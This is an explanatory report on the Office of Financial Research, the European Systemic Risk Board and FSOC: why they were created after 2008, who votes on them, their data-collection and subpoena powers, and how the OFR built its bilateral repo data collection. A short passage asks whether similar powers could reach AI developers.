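# Systemic risk bodies with data collection powers: the Office of Financial Research, the European Systemic Risk Board and the case for similar powers over AI

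## What are the OFR and the ESRB, and why were they created?

The Office of Financial Research (OFR) and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) are public bodies that watch the financial system as a whole for dangers that could spread from one firm or market to the rest. The United States and the European Union created them in 2010, after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The OFR is a data and research office inside the US Treasury. The ESRB is a board based in Frankfurt, on which central bankers hold most of the votes. Neither regulates anyone. The OFR can order financial firms to hand over data, while the ESRB has to ask other authorities for it.

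The difference also matters for artificial intelligence. Developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, hold the internal evidence about those models, and an AI assessment body needs some way to obtain it. An AI assessment body here means any public or international body that reports on the capabilities and risks of AI systems, whether or not it can regulate.

Systemic risk is the risk of a disruption to the financial system that seriously harms the wider economy. This is close to the definition in *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), the EU law that set up the ESRB. The regulation adds that every type of financial firm, market and infrastructure may matter to the system to some degree. Macroprudential work concerns the stability of the whole system, while microprudential supervisors check whether a particular bank or insurer is sound.

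### The failure of Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. It had 209 registered subsidiaries, creditors in the United States alone claimed more than $1 trillion, and the insolvency proceedings ran through more than eighty jurisdictions (Fleming and Sarkar, 2014, *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*).

The Reserve Fund, a $64.8 billion money market fund, had money in Lehman. Such funds take in cash from savers and companies, lend it out for short periods and aim to keep each share worth exactly one dollar. The day after Lehman failed, the Reserve Fund's assets were worth less than a dollar per share. *The National Institute of Finance* (Mendelowitz and Liechty, 2010), testimony to the US Senate, describes what happened next. Investors rushed to withdraw money from the whole $3.5 trillion money market fund industry. Those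 funds were important buyers of commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies issue to pay their running costs, and the $2.2 trillion market for it froze. In remarks reported by Crane Data, a publisher on money market funds, Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), traced the effects as far as the carmaker General Motors.

How much of this could officials see in advance? Mendelowitz and Liechty described them as "flying blind". The Treasury, by their account, had believed that other firms had known of Lehman's troubles for months and had had time to cut their exposure. Bernanke remembered it differently and said that nobody around him had doubted that the failure would be a catastrophe. Both can be right. An official may be sure that a collapse will do great damage and still not know which fund holds the debt, and so not know where the damage will land.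 The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that investigated the crisis for the US government, found that in August 2008, with the collapse a month away, the New York branch of the Federal Reserve was still trying to learn who stood to lose what through Lehman's derivatives. (Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else.)

The same thing happened at the same time with the insurer American International Group (AIG). One of its units had sold $441 billion of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a debt goes bad, on mortgage securities that were losing value fast. The Treasury Secretary learned the extent of the problem while he was already dealing with Lehman. The government could not tell which other firms would fail if AIG did, so it committed almost $200 billion to rescue it.

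### Why no supervisor had the whole picture

In the United States, a financial firm's supervisor depended on the type of firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw the big investment banks, several federal agencies shared oversight of commercial banks, the states regulated insurance companies, and a good deal of lending ran through firms that nobody supervised for soundness. Firms of all these types owed money to one another. A bank examiner could find out what a bank had lent to Lehman, but not what the bank's other trading partners had lent to Lehman, even though their losses could cause the bank to fail.

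Mendelowitz and Liechty gave the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. One investment bank had about $100 million at stake in the fund and could have borne the loss, but it put more than $150 million into the rescue because it did not know how exposed its main trading partners were.

The Inquiry Commission counted the multitrillion-dollar repo market among the parts of the financial system that were "hidden from view". A repo, or repurchase agreement, is a short-term loan made by selling a security and agreeing to buy it back. In part of this market, a clearing house stands between borrower and lender and keeps a record of the deal. In non-centrally cleared bilateral repo, the two parties deal directly, so outsiders have no central record to consult.

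The firms' own records were also poor, so pooling the agencies' files would not have solved the problem. Money and Banking's *Managing Risk and Complexity* (2017) explains that there was no standard way to identify a trading partner among the hundreds of subsidiaries of a large group, and that after Lehman failed, firms could not work out their own exposure to it. Daniel Tarullo, a governor of the Federal Reserve, described the same weakness at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, transcribed in *Equipping Financial Regulators with the Tools Necessary to Monitor Systemic Risk* (2010). He said the stress tests of spring 2009 had shown that large firms differed greatly in their ability to find out what their own trades and exposures were. Regulators still relied on those firms. Mendelowitz and Liechty testified that when the Treasury needed to know whether the surviving banks had enough capital,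 it gave them a few scenarios and had them assess themselves, using the models they had used before the crash.

Ordinary accounts were of limited help. Before the crisis, banks had promised emergency cash to investment vehicles that they kept off their balance sheets, and they routinely valued those promises at close to zero. Liechty (2011) used this case in *Oversight of the Office of Financial Research & Financial Stability Oversight Council* to argue for transaction-level data, meaning one record for each trade or loan, with its parties and terms. No US regulator routinely required such detail at the time.

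Missing data explains only part of the crisis. The Inquiry Commission concluded that regulators "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it." Anton Valukas, the lawyer who examined Lehman's bankruptcy, testified that federal regulators knew by June 2008 that Lehman was padding its reserve of ready cash with risky securities, and let it continue. He also blamed poor cooperation between agencies, Courthouse News reported. Better data would have helped with the Reserve Fund and AIG, but it is much less clear that it would have helped where regulators knew of a danger and left it alone.

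### From a workshop to the Dodd-Frank Act

The American campaign was about data from the start. In February 2009 John Liechty, a professor of marketing and statistics at Penn State University, attended a workshop on financial risk and asked who had data on the entire financial system. The others told him that nobody did and that collecting it would probably take a new law. On the workshop's second day, he and a few other participants sketched a "National Institute of Finance". Their effort led to a volunteer committee that grew to include more than 130 academics, practitioners and regulators and never raised any money. Liechty compared the state of the field to weather forecasting before the United States had a national agency to gather observations and build models from them.

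The institute would have regulatory authority only to set reporting standards, maintain common reference data and "compel the provision of data". Mendelowitz and Liechty saw this narrow authority as an advantage, because an agency that regulates has to report on the results of its own decisions, while the institute would have no such decisions to defend.

Tarullo told the senators he agreed that the government needed authority to collect data from firms it did not supervise, without which its picture would be incomplete, "perhaps dangerously so". But he was wary of creating a separate agency. During the crisis, Federal Reserve staff had suddenly needed to know what discounts lenders were applying to securities in repo deals, and an independent institute with its own priorities might have been slower to request the data. He suggested giving some of the data work to a council of regulators.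 Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner strongly opposed the institute, according to *The Disappointing Office of Financial Research* (2014), an opinion piece by the advocacy group Better Markets.

Senator Jack Reed introduced the proposal as a bill in February 2010, and Senator Christopher Dodd included it in his larger reform, as a member of the committee told DerivSource. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010. The Act kept the proposed institute's power to compel data and its division into a data centre and a research centre, but reduced its independence by placing the new office in the Treasury.

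### From the de Larosière report to Regulation 1092/2010

In October 2008 José Manuel Barroso, President of the European Commission, asked Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, to lead a group of experts on financial supervision in Europe. De Larosière, Balcerowicz and colleagues reported in February 2009 that supervisors had concentrated on individual firms and neglected the system as a whole, and that national supervisors had too often not been frank with one another about the weaknesses of the firms they supervised. They also wrote that there had been "no shortage of comments about worrying developments" before the crisis. Europe had lacked a mechanism to turn such comments into action.

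So the group proposed a European Systemic Risk Council, under the European Central Bank (ECB), that would issue risk warnings with mandatory follow-up. National supervisors would have to give it the information it needed. The group did not want the ECB to supervise individual banks as well, partly because a bank rescue uses taxpayers' money and could expose the central bank to political pressure. The Commission published a draft law on 23 September 2009. On 24 November 2010, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the final version, Regulation 1092/2010, which called the new body the European Systemic Risk Board.

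### Who sits on them, and who votes

The OFR serves the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which the Dodd-Frank Act also created and which the Treasury Secretary chairs. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) lists fifteen members. Ten vote:

- the Treasury Secretary;
- the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission;
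- the heads of three bank and credit union regulators (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration);
- the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency;
- an independent insurance expert whom the President appoints.

The directors of the OFR and the Federal Insurance Office attend without a vote, as do three state regulators, one each for insurance, banking and securities. Many decisions also need the Treasury Secretary to vote in favour, which effectively gives the Secretary a veto.

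The President appoints the OFR's director for six years, with the Senate's consent. The director must consult the Treasury Secretary on budget, staff and research plans but has sole discretion over the office's statutory duties. The law does not protect the director from dismissal, which limits the director's independence.

The General Board, chaired by the President of the ECB, makes the ESRB's decisions. The other voting members are the ECB's Vice-President, the governors of the national central banks, one representative of the European Commission, four people from the ESRB's scientific and technical advisory committees, and the chairs of the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. Central bankers can hold 29 of the 37 votes, two for the ECB and one for each of the 27 member states. A country whose central bank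 does not lead on financial stability may instead send someone from the authority that does. National supervisors and three chairs of other EU bodies attend without a vote. The ECB supplies the secretariat, which does the daily analytical work.

The two memberships carry different risks. FSOC's priorities are in practice those of the Treasury Secretary, as the Congressional Research Service observes, so they can change with an election. The ESRB is better protected from such changes because, since 2019, nobody on its General Board may hold a post in a member state's central government. But it often addresses its advice to national authorities, and the people who vote on that advice come largely from those authorities.

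### Four powers that are easy to confuse

A body that studies risk may be able to collect data, publish findings, issue warnings or compel action, and it can have one of these powers without the others. The OFR can collect data by subpoena, a court-enforceable order to produce evidence. When such a body publishes findings for legislators and the public, it usually aggregates the data so that no reader can identify a single firm.

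An ESRB warning is a formal notice that a systemic risk is significant, without prescribing a remedy. A recommendation formally calls for specific action by a deadline. Compelling action means making a firm or an authority change what it does, for instance making a firm hold more capital.

| Power | OFR | FSOC | ESRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Yes, by order to financial firms | Through the OFR and member agencies | By request to other authorities |
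| Publish | Yes: research, aggregate data, annual report | Yes: annual report | Yes, but a warning or recommendation needs a two-thirds vote to become public |
| Warn | No formal warnings; reports to Congress | Can alert Congress and recommend action to regulators | Yes: formal warnings and recommendations |
| Compel action | No | No, but can place a nonbank firm under Federal Reserve supervision | No, but those who receive a recommendation must act or explain |

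FSOC comes closest to being able to compel action. It can designate a nonbank financial firm as systemically important by a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, and the Federal Reserve then supervises that firm. It has designated four firms and had released all of them by 2018. As of November 2025, it had used its formal power to recommend reforms to a regulator once, in 2012, on money market funds.

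The ESRB relies on a duty to "act or explain", under which recipients of its recommendations must report what they did in response or justify doing nothing. If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs the recipients, the European Parliament, the Council of the EU and the relevant ESAs. De Larosière and colleagues had also wanted the new body to refer a supervisor's inadequate response to a committee of senior finance officials "with a view to further action being taken against that supervisor", but the regulation does not include this step.

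## What data can the OFR demand, and from whom?

The OFR can order most American companies whose main business is finance to report their trades and holdings, and a court can enforce the order. It has no such power over companies in other industries. Before it requests data from a regulated firm, it must check what data the firm's regulators already have. These rules are in sections 151 to 154 of the Dodd-Frank Act (12 U.S.C. §§ 5341–5344).

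### Reports, transactions and positions

Section 154 (*Organizational structure; responsibilities of primary programmatic units* in the U.S. Code) names four sources for the OFR's data: FSOC's member agencies, commercial data vendors, public sources and financial firms. The OFR may require "periodic and other reports" from firms if FSOC decides that it should, or if the OFR's director does after consulting FSOC. The reports must help to assess whether the firm, or a market or activity in which it takes part, threatens U.S. financial stability. Because the test covers markets as well as firms, the OFR can order even a sound dealer to report if the market it trades in looks fragile.

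Section 154 also obliges the OFR to collect "financial transaction data" and "position data", which section 151 defines. Transaction data describe a contract's structure and legal terms in enough detail to show what the parties owe each other and let an outsider value the contract. Position data cover the assets and liabilities that a firm's trades have put on its balance sheet. They include the names of the trading partners, the firm's own valuation and enough information to check that valuation.

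An analyst who had the terms of the contracts could have put a different value on the promises of emergency cash that banks kept off their balance sheets before the crisis. Those promises would probably have counted as transaction data, since the Act defines a "financial contract" as any binding agreement about the future delivery of something of value. They would not have counted as position data, which cover only items on the balance sheet.

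The OFR has a duty to collect data, but the Act sets no deadline or minimum, and the director decides the schedule in consultation with FSOC. The director can therefore start with one market and leave the others for later, as the OFR did with repo.

### A power to make rules, but only about data

Section 153 lists seven purposes for the OFR and lets it make rules for three of them: collecting data for FSOC, standardising data, and helping member agencies decide what data to collect and in what form. The other four include research and designing risk measures. An OFR rule can require a lender to report the discount it applies to a security in a repo deal, but not to increase that discount.

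A standing collection goes through the ordinary process for federal regulations, which is slow. The OFR proposed its most recent repo rule, *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024), in January 2023. It took comments for sixty days, received more than thirty letters and published the final version in May 2024. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the President's executive office, also had to approve the collection under a general law on government paperwork, which gives the White House a say that sections 151 to 154 do not mention.

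### Which companies are "financial companies"?

The OFR's power over firms extends only to a "financial company". Section 151 borrows the term from Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, which governs how the government winds up a failing financial firm. Under Title II's *Definitions* in the U.S. Code, a financial company has to meet three conditions:

- It is an American company, incorporated or organised under federal or state law.
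- It is a bank holding company (a company that controls a bank), a nonbank firm that the Federal Reserve supervises, or a company "predominantly engaged" in financial activities. Subsidiaries of these companies count too if they are themselves predominantly financial.
- It is not a government body, a lender in the Farm Credit System, or one of the housing finance institutions Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks.

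Section 151 adds insured banks and insurance companies. The OFR has to request data on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which sits on FSOC.

A company is predominantly engaged in finance if at least 85 percent of its consolidated revenue came from financial activities in either of its last two financial years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation applies this test in a regulation, *Predominantly engaged in activities that are financial or incidental thereto*, in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Financial activities include lending, insurance, dealing in securities, investing for others, preparing tax returns and giving career advice to bank employees.

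The definition was written to decide which failing firms the government may wind up, so it may not suit a data office. One commenter on the 2024 rule called it too limited for that reason, but the OFR kept it. It produces odd results in some hard cases.

An American hedge fund and the firm that manages it are both financial companies, because the list of financial activities includes investing for others and giving investment advice. A fund organised offshore is not a financial company, but if an American firm manages it, the OFR can order the manager to report. The OFR's 2024 rule counts the borrowing of all the funds that a manager advises. One commenter wanted fund managers left out, arguing that their trades nearly always have a dealer on the other side who would report them. The OFR replied that nobody could know how many trades had no dealer without collecting the data.

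Whether a foreign bank's American arm counts as a financial company depends on its legal form. A subsidiary incorporated in the United States counts, but a branch doesn't, even if it does the same business, because it is legally part of the foreign bank. When such a branch trades in non-centrally cleared bilateral repo, the OFR learns of the deal only if the other party has to report it. The location of the trade makes no difference, so an American company has to report the deals it settles abroad.

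Banks increasingly keep their records with a few large cloud providers, and the failure of one could disrupt many banks at once. In a January 2022 letter, Senator Jack Reed, who had introduced the bill behind the OFR, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the OFR planned to collect data on these providers (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2022). It could hardly collect the data from them directly. Under the regulation (eCFR), data processing and storage count as financial only if the data are "financial, banking or economic". A provider that earned 10 percent of its revenue from storing bank records would be far below the 85 percent threshold. A specialist that processes payments for banks and does little else might qualify. For the large providers, the OFR would have to ask the banks what they buy and from whom.

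The revenue test also rules out a developer of general-purpose models. Its income comes from subscriptions and from selling access to its models. Even if everything it sold to banks counted as processing financial data, the total would be far below 85 percent of its revenue. A company that sells only credit-scoring models could pass, and so could a hedge fund that trains its own models. If a developer set up a lending business as a separate company, only that separate company would be a financial company. In any of these cases, the OFR could ask only for data that bear on financial stability, not for a developer's tests of whether its model helps people make weapons.

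### How the subpoena works

If a firm does not hand over data the OFR has requested, the director can issue a subpoena under the conditions set by Section 153, as printed in the U.S. Code.

Before issuing a subpoena, the director must find in writing that the OFR needs the data for its statutory work and that it has coordinated with the firm's main regulator. The director can then sign the subpoena without a judge's prior approval, and someone the director has designated serves it on the firm.

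If a firm ignores a subpoena, the OFR has to ask a federal district court to order the firm to comply, because the OFR cannot punish the firm itself. If the firm disobeys the court order, the judge can hold it in contempt. The firm can therefore make its case to a judge before it faces any penalty under this clause.

### Has the OFR ever issued one?

The OFR apparently did not use its subpoena power in its first thirteen years, but the evidence is second-hand. At a Senate hearing in April 2023, Warren said that the OFR "apparently never once has used this authority", according to the transcript in *At Hearing, Senator Warren Secures Commitment from OFR Nominee* (2023) from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. *Senior Democrat calls for reinvigoration of post-Dodd Frank research office*, in the trade newspaper American Banker, states the same thing without the "apparently". The Pinpoint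 Policy Institute writes, more vaguely, that the OFR has "generally not invoked" the power. None of them cites an OFR record. On the day of the hearing, Warren and Reed (2023) were still asking the OFR how many subpoenas it had sent since January 2021 to crypto lenders and to issuers of stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value.

Even if the OFR has never issued a subpoena, it has compelled firms to report. Its repo rules are binding, and it would need a subpoena only if a firm refused to comply. So the lack of subpoenas may partly mean that firms obey the rules. It may also mean that the OFR has avoided asking for data that firms would resist providing, which is closer to the senators' view. They pointed out that the OFR had complained in its annual reports for 2021 and 2022 of too little information about the assets behind stablecoins, and they asked what had stopped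 it from collecting that information. The law may be part of the answer, since it does not count an issuer organised abroad as a financial company.

Reed later suggested that the OFR use its subpoena power to find out who was bearing the risk in synthetic risk transfers, deals in which banks pay investors to take on the risk of losses on their loans. According to American Banker, he said that he was not proposing "fishing expeditions" and that the OFR could not examine the opaque parts of the markets without a confirmed director. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of November 2025, the OFR had not had one since 2022. Reed's complaint has some force because a subpoena needs the director's signature, although the OFR did issue its 2024 rule under an acting director.

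A Senate bill of April 2025 would stop the OFR from subpoenaing insurance companies, according to a summary in The Lobby News, *Insurance Data Protection Act*. The bill would also end the subpoena power of the Federal Insurance Office, another Treasury office. In 2022 that office cited that power when it proposed to make insurers report climate-related data by postal code, according to the Pinpoint Policy Institute.

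### Consultation and the duty to use existing data first

The director must consult FSOC before requiring reports and the Treasury Secretary before making rules. Neither has to consent, but a director who overrode the Secretary would risk dismissal by the President.

The duty to use existing data probably restricts the OFR more in practice. If another authority, domestic or foreign, regulates a firm, the OFR must coordinate with that authority before requiring a report from the firm, and must rely "whenever possible" on information the authority already has. Congress wanted to spare firms from reporting the same thing twice.

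The 2024 rule shows how the OFR reads this duty. One commenter objected that advisers to private funds already gave the government extensive information on a regulatory report, Form PF. The OFR replied that it had looked for another daily collection with one record per transaction and found none, and that no commenter had pointed to one, so it kept the fund managers in the rule. But it left out loans of securities, which resemble repo, because the SEC had just adopted a rule that would make firms report them elsewhere. So the OFR treats existing data on the same subject as good enough only if they are also detailed and frequent enough for the purpose.

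The OFR can compel a hedge fund to provide data, but sections 151 to 154 give it no way to compel the SEC. The Act authorises member agencies to give information to FSOC but does not require them to (U.S. Code, *Council authority*). Allen (2020), a law professor, argued in *Resurrecting the Office of Financial Research* that the incoming Biden administration could rebuild the OFR without new legislation. She was not much troubled by its lack of power over agencies, and thought there were informal ways to encourage them to share data. That may be so, but informal ways depend on the agencies' goodwill, and the OFR's duty to look in their files first makes it more dependent on that goodwill.

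### Setting standards for other agencies' data

Data from different agencies are hard to combine if each agency names firms and describes loans differently. Section 153 therefore lets the OFR write regulations that standardise the types and formats of data that agencies collect on FSOC's behalf. The agencies must implement these regulations in consultation with the OFR.

If an agency has not applied the standard to the firms it oversees within three years of the final regulation, the OFR may do so itself after consulting the Treasury Secretary. But the same paragraph of the U.S. Code preserves each agency's right to collect data under other laws in whatever format it chooses. At worst, a firm could end up reporting the same loan in two formats, one for the OFR and one for its regulator.

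The OFR must also publish its reporting formats and reference databases of financial companies and instruments. It has promoted the Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies each legal entity in a transaction. The code would have helped the firms that could not add up their exposure to Lehman's subsidiaries. Because some borrowers and lenders still have no code, the OFR's 2024 rule required firms to report the names of borrowers and lenders as well. Warren and Reed also asked whether regulators could use the codes to combine all of a group's subsidiaries and see its total exposure.

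### Collecting information for FSOC

FSOC has its own powers to demand reports, which it exercises through the OFR. These powers matter most when FSOC is considering whether to place a nonbank firm under Federal Reserve supervision. Under the U.S. Code's *Council authority*, FSOC starts with the information its member agencies and the OFR already have. If that is not enough, it can have the OFR require reports from the firm, again after coordinating with the firm's regulator. For a foreign firm, the OFR consults the foreign regulator where appropriate and uses that regulator's data where it can, in English translation.

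If FSOC still cannot tell whether an American firm is a threat, it can ask the Federal Reserve to examine the firm solely to determine whether it should be supervised. FSOC would vote only after that, weighing factors such as how much the firm has borrowed, what it keeps off its balance sheet and how closely its business is tied to other large firms.

This route covers some companies that the OFR cannot reach on its own. Under the eCFR's *Nonbank companies “predominantly engaged” in financial activities*, a company is a nonbank financial company if 85 percent of either its revenue or its assets is financial, whereas the OFR's own definition is based only on revenue. The route also covers foreign companies. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2013), a foreign bank with an American branch is treated as a bank holding company, so FSOC can demand reports from it. It is doubtful that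 the OFR could enforce that demand, because its subpoena works only against a "financial company", which has to be American.

A further power, in the U.S. Code's *Reports*, lets FSOC keep watch on the largest firms.

| | The OFR's own power | FSOC, through the OFR | FSOC's power over the largest firms, through the OFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Any American "financial company" | Nonbank financial companies and bank holding companies, including foreign ones | Bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets, nonbanks under Federal Reserve supervision, and their subsidiaries |
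| Purpose | To assess a threat from a firm, market or activity | The same | To keep FSOC informed of a firm's finances, risk controls, dealings with its banks and potential to disrupt markets |
| Use of existing data | "Whenever possible" | "Whenever possible" | "To the fullest extent possible" |

The threshold for bank holding companies was $50 billion until Congress raised it in 2018. No nonbank firm is still designated, so in practice the power over the largest firms now applies only to big banking groups.

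## How did the OFR turn its power into data on the repo market?

The OFR took more than fourteen years to turn its legal power into daily data on the part of the repo market that regulators knew least about. The Dodd-Frank Act became law in July 2010. The first daily reports on non-centrally cleared bilateral repo were due on 3 December 2024, and a second group of firms had to start reporting on 1 July 2025, according to the OFR's *Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo Data*. Before requiring these reports, the OFR had twice asked dealers to provide data voluntarily and had written a rule for a part of the market that was easier to reach.

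### One loan, in numbers

Suppose a hedge fund owns US government bonds (Treasuries) worth $100 million and needs cash overnight. It sells the bonds to a dealer for $98 million and agrees to buy them back the next day. The bonds are the collateral, and the $2 million difference between their value and the cash is the haircut, here 2 percent.

The dealer charges an annual interest rate of 4.12 percent. *Affiliate Repo* (Cenicola, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the average for bilateral loans of this kind between unrelated firms in the second half of 2025. Repo interest is based on a 360-day year, so one night costs $98 million × 0.0412 ÷ 360, or about $11,216. The next day the fund pays $98,011,216 and gets its bonds back.

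The haircut protects the dealer. If the fund fails overnight and the bonds lose 1 percent of their value, the dealer can sell them for $99 million and recover the whole loan. With no haircut, the dealer would have lent $100 million against the same bonds and lost about $1 million.

The haircut also limits how much the fund can borrow. At 2 percent, every $2 million of the fund's own money supports $100 million of bonds. At zero, the fund needs no money of its own, and any limit on its borrowing must come from elsewhere. A fund that has borrowed heavily may have to sell its bonds quickly when lenders pull back, which pushes down the price for other holders.

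### Where the records were

The Fixed Income Clearing Corporation (FICC) is the clearing house for repo. In tri-party repo, Bank of New York Mellon (BNY), a custodian bank, manages the collateral and settles the loan, so it too has a record of every deal.

The bilateral market had no central record, so regulators could only estimate its size. They took the total repo reported by primary dealers, the firms that trade directly with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and subtracted the tri-party part. The result did not identify the parties, so it could not show any one firm's total exposure. Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, had repo deals with 75 firms. The OFR noted in its 2024 rule that many of them reportedly did not understand the fund's total exposure.

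The sizes below are daily averages for the third quarter of 2025, from the OFR's *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025).

| Part of the market | Who has a central record | Who collects the data | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-party, not centrally cleared | BNY | Federal Reserve | $3.1 trillion |
| Centrally cleared | FICC | OFR, under its 2019 rule | $4.4 trillion |
| Non-centrally cleared bilateral | Nobody | OFR, under its 2024 rule | $5.0 trillion |

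### The first volunteers and the first rule

In 2014 the OFR and the Federal Reserve, with advice from the SEC, asked large dealers to share data on their bilateral trades. The OFR described this as the first time it had gone directly to the industry for market data. Nine banking groups agreed, including Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan and Deutsche Bank, and they had a say in what data the OFR would gather.

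On three days in early 2015, their dealers reported every outstanding bilateral repo in dollars, along with securities loans that served the same purpose. This came to about 700,000 trades each day. Baklanova, Caglio and colleagues calculated in *The U.S. Bilateral Repo Market* (2016) that the dealers had lent $1.6 trillion on average and borrowed almost $1 trillion, roughly half of the estimated market. Treasuries were the most common collateral, and more than half of the loans against them were overnight or open to recall at any time. Almost a third of the trades by value were between companies in the same group.

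The pilot left out the smaller dealers, so if business moved to them, the OFR would not see it. The data it did receive were also poor in places. Because the firms were volunteers, the OFR took the data in whatever form each firm kept them. The same trading partner appeared under different names in different dealers' files, which made it hard to trace the connections between firms that a systemic risk office most needs to know about. Trades worth almost 16 percent of the total had no maturity date, and the researchers discarded all of one firm's interest rates. Some firms kept the terms of a trade in one system and the identity of the trading partner in another. Baklanova and colleagues thought firms would have more reason to automate the work if the collection were permanent. The OFR's *Lessons from the Bilateral Repo Data Collection Pilot* (2016) also linked the voluntary approach to lower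 data quality.

FSOC called for a permanent repo collection in 2016. The OFR started with centrally cleared repo, where a single company, FICC, could report for the whole market. The OFR published its rule for this collection in February 2019, eight and a half years after the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule required more than 70 items of data in three files, but it did not cover the loans outside the clearing house that the 2015 pilot had sampled.

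Repo rates jumped in September 2019, and in March 2020 a fall in Treasury prices spread to the repo market. The OFR later wrote that regulators could not observe a substantial part of repo activity during either episode. In February 2022, FSOC supported its hedge fund working group's recommendation that the OFR look for ways to fill this gap in the data.

### The second volunteers

In June 2022 nine dealers gave the OFR another three days of data, covering more than 70,000 transactions, according to the OFR's *Update on OFR's Efforts to Fill Key Gap in Financial Data* (2023). On the first of those days they had borrowed $373 billion and lent $536 billion in the bilateral market. Nobody knew the market's total size, so the OFR assumed it was about $2 trillion and estimated on that basis that these sums made up about half of it.

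In *OFR's Pilot Provides Unique Window Into the Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo Market* (2022), OFR and Federal Reserve economists reported that 74 percent of the lending against Treasuries in the pilot had no haircut. In tri-party repo, the median haircut on Treasuries had been 2 percent for more than a decade.

Many dealers considered a zero haircut reasonable when a hedge fund's repo loan was offset by another loan with the same dealer. For example, a fund may believe that an older Treasury is cheap compared with a newer one. It borrows the newer bond from a dealer, handing over cash as security, and sells it. It then buys the older bond with a repo loan from the same dealer, so hardly any cash changes hands between them. The dealer still takes some risk. If the fund fails, the dealer is left with the older bond and may not get the newer one back, so it loses money if the older bond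 has fallen in price against the newer one.

The pilot's three days of data could not show whether haircuts rose in a crisis. The OFR also could not fully separate loans within a banking group from loans between unrelated firms, or tell how far dealers protected themselves by managing the risk of a client's whole portfolio. The pilot was more useful as preparation for a permanent collection, which is how the OFR's *Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo* (2022) had presented it. The office later drew on the pilot to write the technical instructions for firms.

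### What the 2024 rule requires

When the OFR (2023) proposed a permanent collection in January 2023, it wanted 33 items of data on each loan from about 40 firms. The final rule of May 2024 has 32 items and covers two groups:

- Brokers and dealers have to report if they owed or guaranteed an average of at least $10 billion a day in non-centrally cleared bilateral repo over the previous quarter.
- Other financial companies have to report if they have more than $1 billion in assets, or manage that much for others, and reach the same $10 billion. They count only deals with firms that are not brokers or dealers, to limit double reporting.

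Only borrowing and guarantees count towards the threshold, but a firm that reaches it must report its lending too. It can stop reporting after four consecutive quarters below $10 billion.

The OFR expected the rule to capture more than 90 percent of the market at first, and no commenter objected to the $10 billion threshold. The office conceded that smaller sums can be dangerous. The Reserve Fund, whose losses on Lehman started the run on money market funds in 2008, held only $785 million of Lehman's debt. That example supports a lower threshold at least as well as the one the OFR chose. The better argument for $10 billion is that forty firms accounted for nearly all the lending.

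For the loan in the example above, the dealer would report both parties' names and Legal Entity Identifiers, the time of the trade, the start and end dates, the $98 million lent and the amount due back. It would also report the interest rate, the haircut, and the identifier, quantity and market value of the bonds, along with the currency, the trading platform and any guarantee. The file is due by 11 a.m. Eastern Time on the next business day.

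The OFR estimated that reporting would cost each firm $99,076 a year. This assumes three hours of work on each of 252 business days at $131 an hour, plus $40 to renew the firm's identifier. For forty firms, the total would be about $4 million a year. The estimate covers recurring work, not the cost of building a reporting system. Several firms complained about the burden, but none supplied its own figure.

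### What the firms objected to

Most commenters supported the collection. Some asked the OFR to limit it to loans against Treasuries, which are the most standardised. The OFR refused because riskier collateral ends up in the bilateral market. Primary dealers used that market for 95 percent of their loans against corporate bonds, asset-backed securities and other collateral that the clearing house did not accept.

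Several commenters asked the OFR to leave out loans between companies in the same group, describing them as internal housekeeping with no effect on the market. The OFR replied that a large transfer of cash from a bank to its own dealer could be an early sign that the dealer was running short of cash.

Firms also asked for up to three days to file each report, instead of one. The OFR pointed out that FICC already delivered a larger file by the next day. It was more flexible about preparation time. It had proposed that firms comply 90 days after the rule took effect, and some had asked for twelve or eighteen months. It gave brokers and dealers 150 days and everyone else 270.

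The OFR's proposal had left out sell/buy-backs, which serve the same purpose as repo under a slightly different contract. A commenter explained that the paperwork for the two was now almost identical, and the OFR broadened the rule to include sell/buy-backs, partly so that firms could not avoid reporting by relabelling their loans.

The OFR's main concession was on netting. It had proposed a field showing whether a lender offset its repo loans to a client against its other dealings with that client. Two commenters said that firms did not record this trade by trade and would have to make subjective judgements about it. The OFR dropped the field but left open collecting the information in another way, noting that nobody had disputed why it mattered. The field would have helped show whether lenders who take no haircut have some other protection, a question the 2022 pilot had left open.

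In December 2023 the SEC ordered that most repo against Treasuries go through a clearing house by June 2026, which raised more doubt about the OFR's rule than the comments did. The OFR calculated that the bilateral market would shrink from $2.3 trillion to between $300 billion and $600 billion, and that only six to fifteen firms would still have to report. The OFR went ahead with the rule because it expected the remaining loans to be the riskiest, with weaker borrowers and poorer collateral.

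### The delay and the waiver

Brokers and dealers started reporting on time in December 2024. The second group was due to comply on 1 April 2025, but trade associations asked for extra time, in some cases more than a year. Many companies in this group had never had to report individual trades. They had trouble automating the reports and working out whether they had reached the threshold, and they found few outside providers who could file for them.

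The OFR granted a 90-day delay, until 30 June 2025. It noted that the associations had described their difficulties only in general terms and had not justified a longer delay. It also worried that firms without working systems would send bad data, a problem it had had with volunteers ten years earlier.

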